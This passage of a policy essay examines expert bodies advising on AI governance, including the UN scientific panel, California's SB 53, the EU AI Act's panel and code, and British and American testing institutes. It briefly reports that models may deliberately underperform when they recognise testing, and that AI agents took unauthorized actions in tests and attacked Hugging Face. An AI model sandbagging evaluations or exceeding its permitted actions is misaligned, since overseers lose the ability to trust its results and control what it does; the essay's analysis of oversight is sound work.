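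His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, acknowledged to the Assembly that forty people who have to agree move towards the centre, so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She defended consensus on the grounds that scientists from rival countries had looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusions. That makes a finding harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda, especially when the 40 include Americans, Chinese and a Russian. But a consensus report is less useful to a government that wants to know how bad the worst plausible outcome is, because experts disagree most about that.

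### What it found about developers testing themselves

In a report published on 1 July 2026, the panel found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate the safety of their own systems. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel wrote that without rigorous independent testing of the kind that drug and aircraft makers face, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies also decide for themselves how dangerous a model must be before they restrict its release, and nobody outside the company verifies those thresholds.

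Even an honest developer's tests may give the wrong result. The panel warned that models may recognise when someone is testing them and perform worse on purpose, which would make a dangerous model look safe. One possible check is to train a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can do that with a closed model only if the company grants deeper access than evaluators usually get, so this check also depends on the company's goodwill.

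This finding was unwelcome to the companies, but none of the panel members who work for large technology firms recorded a dissent. Their agreement is some evidence against the suspicion that industry had captured the panel. The evidence is weak, though, because the panel was repeating a conclusion that other experts had already published in the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the passage cites.

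For the same reason, a government should not count the two reports as independent opinions. They review much of the same research, one cites the other on this point, and Bengio helped lead both. Britain's delegate asked at the June briefing how the panel would avoid duplicating the earlier report.

### The dispute over independence

A week after the report's publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to trust its members simply because they were scientists. They objected that outsiders could not check whether anyone had captured the panel, but did not claim that anyone had.

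Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Ressa told the Assembly that members made these disclosures continuously and raised concerns about undue influence openly among themselves. But the July report contains no declarations by individual members. Its three-sentence statement on independence mentions only that members serve in a personal capacity, their promise not to take instructions and the UN's general rules for experts. The statement barely addresses the EU's question from June about how the panel managed conflicts in practice, given how many members had ties to technology companies and AI labs.

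Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can make members step aside. The committee is probably more urgent, because some confidentiality is acceptable if someone other than the members judges their conflicts. The panel has described no such arrangement.

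The panel's funding is equally hard to assess. Under the resolution, Guterres was to support the panel "within existing resources". A journalist pointed out at his press conference in February that the UN was running out of money, and Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding, according to a United Nations transcript. The July report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by eBay's founder. It does not list amounts or conditions, or separate cash from help in kind.

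None of these three countries is home to many leading developers, so their governments have less at stake than the United States or China would. The panel's need to keep asking for money is a bigger weakness. In June, Bengio used part of his briefing to request funding for more meetings like the one in Madrid. Tucker and colleagues suggest a pooled fund, which would make it harder for any one donor to punish an unwelcome finding.

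They also disclosed their own ties in a few lines at the foot of the article. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article has received Omidyar money.

#### Smoothed disagreement

The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. According to Tucker and colleagues, it smoothed over the disagreement instead, noting only that members were not expected to endorse every point. This criticism is partly unfair, because the report presents both a US study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs and Danish data showing almost no effect. It also lists questions on which the panel could not draw confident conclusions, including how much AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics.

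Readers can therefore see where the studies conflict but not where the panel's members disagreed. Bengio said that reaching consensus sometimes meant writing about what a sufficient majority agreed on. A legislator cannot tell which sentences all 40 members would have put more strongly and which barely had enough support to be included. The panel could publish how many members supported each contested finding, much as the FDA's committees vote in public. However, members from some countries might then find it harder to disagree with their governments.

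#### Whose evidence the panel used

Tucker and colleagues also thought it inconsistent for the panel to warn about developers assessing themselves while relying on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. However, the report's main measures of progress come from organisations other than the developers being assessed. The panel took some test scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation, others from Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, and its estimate of how fast AI agents are improving from METR. These sources do have ties to the industry. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the tests in the report, and METR depends on companies for access.

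The criticism applies more strongly to safety, because a review of published research cannot correct for tests that companies ran but did not publish.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's wording rather than its evidence, arguing that its definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", whereas the OECD's 2019 definition referred to objectives defined by humans. Salvaggio is right that official definitions often end up in laws. But the panel also wrote that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", so a reader of the whole report would not conclude that nobody was responsible.

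#### Members from industry

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel had their main job at a large US technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). In it, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, doubted that the panel could be protected from the industry's influence, though almost every government in the negotiations had wanted it to be.

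The four employees could not outvote the other 36 members, but they might still have had considerable influence over first drafts. If each member joined one working group, the groups averaged fewer than six people, and one well-informed employee could strongly influence what a group that small regarded as settled. Open drafts and meetings were a check on this if members, who already had two or three meetings a week, had time to read one another's work.

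There is a decent case for including AI company employees. The UN chose panel members for their expertise and wanted a mix of backgrounds, including the private sector. People who build these systems may notice when a published claim is out of date or a test is badly designed, and engineers from industry greatly helped the ozone panels. But an AI company's employee may know about unpublished results and be forbidden to mention them. The panel then gets the person's loyalties without the most valuable part of their knowledge. An ordinary employee is also tied to only one company, as were the members who showed the clearest bias in Pham-Kanter's study of drug committees.

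In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a donor is more remote than a job at the company, and some early funders of AI companies also fund research into their dangers. Still, such a donor may have a financial stake in a company's success, and a rule that covers only employment would miss it.

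#### Independence from governments and from the UN

Governments disagreed much more about their own role than about the industry's. According to Oweke, the developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. The richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

Developing countries had a reasonable argument for linking the panel to governments. Governments tend to trust an assessment they helped to shape, and without a link to them a panel may produce excellent reports that nobody uses. It could also come to focus on the concerns of the countries where most AI researchers live. The opposing argument is that governments would use the link to remove material that embarrassed them, as some have at the IPCC. The richer countries mostly won, but the Secretary-General had to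 consider governments' nominations, and the panel has said it is ready to take on tasks set by governments.

At the June briefing, governments openly asked for reports that suited them. India did not want the panel to focus solely on risks. Russia wanted it to concentrate on the interests of the "global majority" and complained that a small group of states controlled the technology. China and the bloc of developing countries hoped for practical recommendations, which the mandate rules out, and Bengio told them there would be none. France urged the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Ressa distinguished this kind of interest from interference, and there is nothing improper about a public request. But the panel depends on these governments for money and reappointment, which gives it a reason to accommodate them.

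Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies because UN agencies compete for work on AI. The office still coordinates the secretariat, and it was one of the three bodies that reviewed the candidates. Nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies assisted with the report, but the staff who helped draft it answered to the panel on its content.

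In the report, the panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and said a global AI fund proposed by Guterres might help poorer countries. Both may be good ideas, but a sceptic in Washington would expect a panel with a UN secretariat to favour them.

### What governments have done with the reports

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. They had received the panel's report five days earlier, and the meeting was already due to take place. But unlike the meetings that receive the ozone panels' reports, the Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything, so governments could at most agree on measures to pursue at home.

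Companies had another way to reach governments that week. The AI for Good Global Commission, convened by the UN and its telecommunications agency, was due to hold its first meeting in the same city on 8 July. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the chief executive of the software company Salesforce would co-chair it with the president of Rwanda, and that the head of Amazon would be a member. The telecommunications agency also provides staff for the scientific panel. Keeping companies at a distance from the panel does less to limit their influence if their executives can advise the UN directly.

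Citations of these reports are easier to find than decisions the reports changed. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report, and the experts who advised California in 2025 drew on its first edition. These citations show that other experts found the work useful. A citation by a government would be little evidence of influence by itself, since neither report prescribes a policy.

If a ministry that had publicly opposed compulsory outside testing required it a few months after the panel's report and cited the passage on developer goodwill, that would be much better evidence of influence against the interests of firms or governments. Three months is too soon to expect this from the UN panel. The International AI Safety Report has had longer, but the American government stopped backing it, which suggests that one edition's findings did not even secure support for the next.

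Governments can act quickly without international scientific assessments. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues describe this as an exercise of executive discretion outside any statutory process. The UN panel had not yet published anything, and an annual report would have been little help to an official who had to decide within days whether a particular model was safe enough to restore.

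### Annual reports in a field that moves in months

Bengio's team finished writing the first full International AI Safety Report in early December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier models, so Bengio added a note about them. The team published a short "Key Update" on new capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November, because the field was changing too quickly for a single yearly report.

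The table shows the best scores on three difficult tests that both bodies used to track progress. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many fields, FrontierMath covers advanced mathematics, and GPQA Diamond covers doctoral-level science. The first two columns are from Bengio and colleagues, and the last is from the United Nations report.

| Test | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 report |
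|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% | 45% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | about 85% | about 95% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. The UN panel put the leading FrontierMath score in January 2025 at 19%, almost twice the figure in the first column. Either way, someone who relied on the October update nine months later would have badly underestimated what AI could do in mathematics.

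The panel also cited an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow between 3.3 and 8 times during a one-year reporting cycle. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, and even doubling every seven months would increase the length more than a thousandfold in six years. The trend cannot be assumed to continue that long, but it shows why the UN did not copy the IPCC's timetable.

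Before the UN settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each working group publish a report twice a year, with an update six months later and extra reports on urgent topics. Governments chose one annual report, up to two briefings a year for the General Assembly, and "thematic briefs" when the panel thinks they are needed. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

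The briefs could cover sudden changes, but the topics the panel has named so far include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets. The EU's first suggestion was a brief on recent developments in AI. If the panel does not write one, governments may have to get most of their news about new models from the companies that release them.

Publishing quickly leaves less time for review. Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and that the IPCC's long cycle allows extensive review of drafts. The July report was also written quickly, and Bengio said afterwards only that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. A mistake in a hurried brief would give companies and hostile governments an easy reason to ignore the next one.

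The panel could update some findings less often than others. Test scores can be out of date by the time a report is printed, and a testing institute with access to new models is better placed to provide them. The finding that developers design their own safety tests will stay true until a law or contract changes the practice, so an annual report is frequent enough. Companies also have little reason to publicise such findings themselves.

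## Expert advice in California and European Union law-making

California's governor received his experts' report in June 2025, while the legislature was still working on a frontier AI bill. Successive versions of the bill therefore show which advice legislators took and which they later dropped. The European Union gave experts formal roles. One group helps enforce its AI law, and another drafted the code of guidance for companies on complying with it.

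### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made frontier developers write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

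Newsom's veto message records what he wanted before the experts advised him. As quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for Assembly members, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted." He objected that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, so the experts did not have to persuade him that companies should have safety protocols.

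Wiener's second bill, SB 53, at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Bommasani and colleagues published the experts' final report on 17 June 2025. By 8 July Wiener had amended the bill to add safety protocols, a public report on each new model and a duty to report serious incidents.

Much of the experts' evidence of danger came from the companies themselves, so the experts depended partly on what those companies chose to publish. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that signs of biological and other severe risks had grown since their March draft, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

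### What survived

The table compares the experts' report with the July bill and with the law that Newsom signed on 29 September, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The July bill includes amendments that an Assembly committee made on 16 July. Model weights are the numbers that encode what a model learned in training.

| | Experts' report | July bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
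| Transparency | Publish safety and security practices, test results, data sources and how people use the models | Publish a safety protocol and the results of risk assessments, including those for internal use | Publish a safety framework and summaries of assessments; those for internal use go to the state in confidence |
| Third-party assessment | Encourage independent assessment, protect outside testers from legal threats and disclose their working conditions | Annual audits from 2030; disclose evaluators' access, independence and constraints | No audits; disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
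| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protect employees and contractors who report catastrophic risks | Protect only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public | Both, with any theft of model weights reportable | Both, but theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury |
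| Thresholds | Avoid generic measures of company size; make thresholds easy to update | Computing power and $100 million in revenue; the Attorney General can update the definition | Computing power, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue; only the legislature can change this |

The experts' wording is easiest to trace in a clause about outside evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much access evaluators had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them and whether the developer restricted what they could disclose. The July bill, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would have made developers publish almost exactly this information. The signed law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The public learned from a news report that SecureBio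 had four days to examine Astra. Under the July text, the developer would probably have had to publish that itself.

The July bill also included something close to a duty to respond. A developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasoning, its decision process and the limits of the assessments it relied on. The signed law requires a company to describe how it generally reviews assessments before a release, but not to explain any particular release.

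Removing contractors from the bill affected evaluators as well as temporary staff. The July version barred developers from using contracts to stop outside risk assessors from warning the Attorney General about catastrophic risks. Without that protection, an evaluator that finds something alarming has to rely on what its contract allows.

The incident-reporting rules also departed from the experts' reasoning. The experts had recommended reporting partly because aviation and medicine learn from near misses, but legislators limited several categories to events that cause harm. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who stole a model's weights could train away its safeguards. The state gets no early warning if the law counts such a theft only after someone is hurt.

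Neither version addressed the area where Bommasani and colleagues found companies least transparent, the effects of their models after release. Developers averaged 15% in this area in a 2024 index of their openness. The experts suggested regular reports on how people use models across the economy, but SB 53 requires developers to report only the intended uses. It also did not protect outside researchers from companies that might ban or sue them for testing models, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in 2024.

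Still, companies now have legal duties that many of them opposed. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them. All frontier developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. BSA, a trade group for software companies, had called the incident rules vague and unworkable. Not every late change favoured the companies, since legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

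The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover some kinds of shading. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If the state caught one violation in twenty, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000, or 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Companies may also redact trade secrets from published documents. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, the law doesn't give the state authority to review the redactions, as SB 1047 would have.

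### Who removed the audits

The Assembly's privacy committee added the audits on 16 July despite tech companies' objections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. Auditors would have checked whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

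Trade groups criticized the audits the following month. BSA complained that the bill relied on them prematurely. The Consumer Technology Association wrote in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on AI Legislation* (2025) that adding them showed the bill had "moved in the wrong direction".

The audits were probably dropped from the bill on 29 August, when the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills may proceed, released an amended version. In July the privacy committee had listed six changes that drew on the experts' report, and the audits were the sixth. The floor analysis of the 2 September text lists only the first five.

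In September the privacy committee listed the removal of the audits first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", in a second analysis also called *SB 53* (2025). The committee did not say who had asked for the removal. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group whose members include large technology companies. When reporters asked who was involved in particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer. In November Wiener still could not recall key details, the Public Press reported.

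Legislators cut the audits from the bill to satisfy objections. BSA and CTA had objected to the audits publicly, but the public record does not show whether their letters, a private request from an AI company or the governor's office was decisive. California legislators gave way on audits again in August 2026, when they amended another bill, SB 813, so that developers would not have to undergo them. BSA welcomed that change.

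It is also debatable whether the audits were the experts' idea. The San Francisco Public Press described third-party auditing as one of the report's top recommendations, but Bommasani and colleagues did not ask for compulsory annual audits. They called third-party assessment essential and did not count work by a developer's own contractors, because they wanted assessors with no commercial ties to the company. An auditor hired by the developer would have had such a tie, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this could have made the audits unreliable. The legislators had turned a broad recommendation into a specific duty, and they could remove that duty while still saying that the bill implemented the report.

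### Everyone quoted the experts

The sponsors matched the bill to the report point by point in a letter to legislators. Anthropic, the only frontier developer to support the bill publicly, wrote that the bill put the experts' principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure rather than technical mandates. But disclosure covers only half of that principle. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency was often insufficient without separate means of verification, and by September the bill contained hardly any such means.

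The bill's opponents also used the report. In a letter printed in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) analysis of the 5 September text, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association cited the report's warning against thresholds based on company size. They had a point, because the report gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model, and the law imposes its fullest duties only on companies above a revenue threshold. The San Francisco Public Press counted just five large companies subject to the law: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. But the trade groups exaggerated when they said the bill left out smaller developers, because those using enough computing power must still report incidents and publish basic information.

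Their other main citation was weaker. They objected to sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and claimed the experts had warned against this level of disclosure. The passage they quoted only advises care in revealing specific vulnerabilities. Elsewhere in the report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if it kept the information secure.

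The experts had no formal role after publishing their advice. If they had been required to say whether the September text followed it, legislators would have had an assessment that neither the sponsors nor the trade groups could supply.

### Did the experts cause the law?

The report seems to have changed the bill. The new duties appeared in the bill three weeks after the report's publication, some clauses closely followed the report's text, and the committee said it was adopting the experts' recommendations.

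But many of these ideas were older than the report. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and audits. Bommasani and colleagues noted that bills in New York and Illinois already combined published protocols with annual audits. In 2024, the largest developers had promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

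SB 53 was already a compromise before the late cuts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the new bill did not make developers liable for harm caused by their models. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that Newsom had a strong case for signing because SB 53 drew on a report he had commissioned and no longer contained SB 1047's most controversial provision. Both reasons could have mattered, and Newsom would have had to explain rejecting a bill based on his own experts' advice.

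The report most likely supplied details and made a law easier to sign, while talks with the companies settled how much it would burden them. The report therefore probably had some influence against the interests of the companies that opposed any new duties. There is less evidence that it had influence against the governor's wishes, given what he had written in his veto message. By the time the bill passed, by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), it no longer included the advice that would have given outsiders the most power to check a company's claims.

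### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, created a scientific panel to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission chooses the panel's members for their scientific or technical expertise. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publish declarations of interest. The UN's AI panel did not include such declarations in its first report. In March 2025, the Commission adopted detailed rules that allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

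The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a particular model. It may do this if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", a category that brings extra safety duties. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, test the model or order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company, a way of getting evidence that is not available to the UN panel.

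The word "may" leaves the decision with the Commission. The Act does not oblige it to investigate an alert, though it must inform a board of national representatives before using its powers in response. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, asked in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) for the AI Office to publish a summary of its decision after each alert. It also thought that requiring a qualified majority of the panel to issue an alert set the bar too high, since an alert does not automatically restrict anyone. On a panel of 60, a simple majority would still need 31 votes.

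Even the institute did not want published alerts to name the model or the company. Leaving out the names would protect a company from a mistaken accusation, but it would also prevent insurers and customers from acting on a warning if the Commission did not. In the case of aducanumab, some insurers acted on expert warnings that the regulator had not followed.

There has been little time to test the alert procedure, because the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. An alert would be good evidence of influence if it led the Commission to restrict a model it had previously been willing to leave unrestricted.

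Campaigners worried about the panel's independence before the Commission had chosen any members. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL warned in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It argued that the Commission should exclude anyone with a conflict of interest instead of trying to manage conflicts, and suggested that it consider experts with conflicts for a separate advisory forum.

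ICCL also pointed out that conflicts of interest on the panel could help companies challenge decisions in court. Earlier that year, a drug company had successfully challenged a decision because the experts involved were not objectively impartial. An AI company could use the same argument against a restriction on its model, even if the panel had been right about the danger. Strict independence rules therefore protect the Commission's decisions as well as the panel's reputation.

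Excluding every expert with a tie to an AI company may be harder than ICCL suggested. ICCL thought the Commission would easily find impartial academics because European governments fund many of the best. The Future of Life Institute considered advanced expertise on AI risks scarce worldwide and wanted the panel to have room for people from outside Europe. Both could be right if Europe has many good computer scientists but few who have examined a frontier model. The Act's wording clearly excludes a company's employees, but is less clear about a professor whose laboratory received a company grant three years ago. Public declarations of interests at least let outsiders see how the Commission has decided such cases.

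### Experts who drafted the rules

The AI Act sets out general duties for the providers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet them. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups that wrote the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other participants could comment. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

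The provisions on outside assessment became firmer during drafting. The first draft called for independent assessment as appropriate, which left companies plenty of discretion. By March 2025, the draft normally required it before the release of a model with systemic risk, and the final code largely kept this requirement. The two main exceptions allow a company to skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

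The second exception could matter a great deal because few specialists exist. A company that offered evaluators four days of access and a restrictive contract might find none willing to accept, then release its model based on its own tests. The final text also refers more narrowly to evaluating the model, whereas the March draft covered assessing systemic risks as a whole. An evaluator may test a model competently without learning whether the company's security and staff could contain it.

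Even so, the European code calls for outside evaluation before release, whereas California dropped an audit requirement that would not have taken effect until 2030. One likely reason is that the European experts drafted the code themselves. A company that disliked a clause had to persuade the chairs or the Commission to change it, while the Californian experts had no say once legislators began to negotiate. The code could also be more demanding because companies were free not to sign.

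Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do. Signing gave companies a more predictable way to show compliance, so the signatures are not good evidence that they accepted every clause willingly.

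The chairs faced pressure. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less access. Such meetings had a practical reason, since the providers knew which tests were feasible. But the providers could also exaggerate the difficulty of a test, and the chairs would have struggled to check.

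### How companies influence AI policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of industry influence in the United States. They counted how many interviewees mentioned each channel:

- agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss (15);
- advocacy, including lobbying (13);
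- influence over academics (10);
- control of information (9);
- deference to the industry's status (7);
- influence over the media (7).

The ranking shows which channels of influence came readily to mind, and a channel can be common without being effective. Others may hear about a lobbyist's meetings, but there is no record when a researcher avoids a topic to protect a grant. Seventeen interviews also cannot show what a legislator would have done without the industry's influence, and another group of experts might have ranked the channels differently. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for. In California, for example, a researcher could use it to ask why the debate moved from liability in 2024 to disclosure in 2025, and who asked for the audits to be removed.

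Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than the €113 million they had found in 2023. The figures cover all digital policy, and companies report much of the underlying data themselves, so they cannot show how much went on AI. They do show that the companies can afford to send specialists to every consultation, which few civil society groups can do.

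American AI companies and investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Before supporting an expert body's advice on audits, a legislator now has to consider whether doing so will attract a well-funded opponent at the next election. The fund can have this effect without spending anything in that legislator's district, so its influence is hard to measure from campaign records.

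AI companies disagree about regulation, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such disagreement gives expert bodies a better chance of having their advice adopted, but the advice most likely to benefit is advice that the sympathetic company finds acceptable. Anthropic supported SB 53 after the audit requirement was dropped, and told legislators that the remaining rules would create a level playing field by requiring its competitors to adopt practices it already followed.

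## Government institutes that test AI models

Legislators who hear mostly from companies could get better evidence if they had their own testers. A testing institute can examine a model before its release and compare the results with classified intelligence, which no assessment panel can do. But its staff work for ministers, who may want the companies to invest or may be quarrelling with them. Britain and the United States both set up institutes in 2023, and they have fared very differently since.

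### Britain's institute

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, the world's first with public backing, in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal powers over companies. Developers let it test unreleased models voluntarily and could stop.

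It has more money than its American counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding at almost six times the American figure in mid-2026, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put it at about eight times. The two estimates are compatible because Transformer's included a loan that the American centre had received.

| | British institute | American centre |
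|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | more than 100 technical staff | less than a third of the British total |
| Head in 2026 | interim director, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ | since July, the director of its parent agency |
| Results on named models | still publishing in September 2026 | stopped publishing in June 2026 |
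| Power to demand a model | none | none |

Jade Leung, chief technology officer of what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so she can tell him about an alarming result directly. She previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior staff have led teams there and at Google DeepMind. Their experience helps the institute understand the models it tests, but it also raises the same doubts as drug advisers' past ties to industry.

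In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Jennings-Trace reported in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* that the government insisted the institute's work would not change. The plan also included a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research.

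The government was therefore seeking help from a company whose models its own institute tests. That does not show that anyone softened a result. But ministers can affect what the public learns without changing any results, by limiting what the institute studies. An institute that does not study political bias will not publish awkward findings about it. Governments limited the UN panel in a similar way when they excluded military AI from its mandate.

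### What Britain's findings changed

In April 2026 the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a computer network. Anthropic had considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release and initially gave it to only 12 partners, all American technology or financial firms. The institute's result supported that restriction but did not cause Anthropic to reverse an earlier plan.

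It may have mattered more to people who distrusted Anthropic. A company can gain from exaggerating how powerful its model is, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. A foreign government's testers had much less reason to exaggerate. The White House did move towards more testing over the next two months, but it was also hearing from Anthropic, its own security agencies and worried banks, so it is unclear how much the British institute contributed.

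In August the institute reported that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken unauthorized actions during test runs in July. On 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies defined both incidents and near misses, and recommended that developers start or resume work only when their leaders were satisfied with the risk assessment. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so American officials had a reason to act regardless of the British findings.

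The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The tests did not stop the release, but they may have led OpenAI to improve its safeguards, as earlier British work probably did. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

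Developers generally welcome such discoveries, and none of the three findings is known to have made a developer or government give up something it wanted. But the findings gave outsiders information about unreleased or restricted models that would otherwise have come only from the companies.

### America's centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. In early 2025, after Trump took office, the institute's director left and staff feared deep cuts. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".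 NIST (2025) described the new centre as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

That job could conflict with testing the industry's products, but the centre kept testing them. Some of its staff were among the most respected technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

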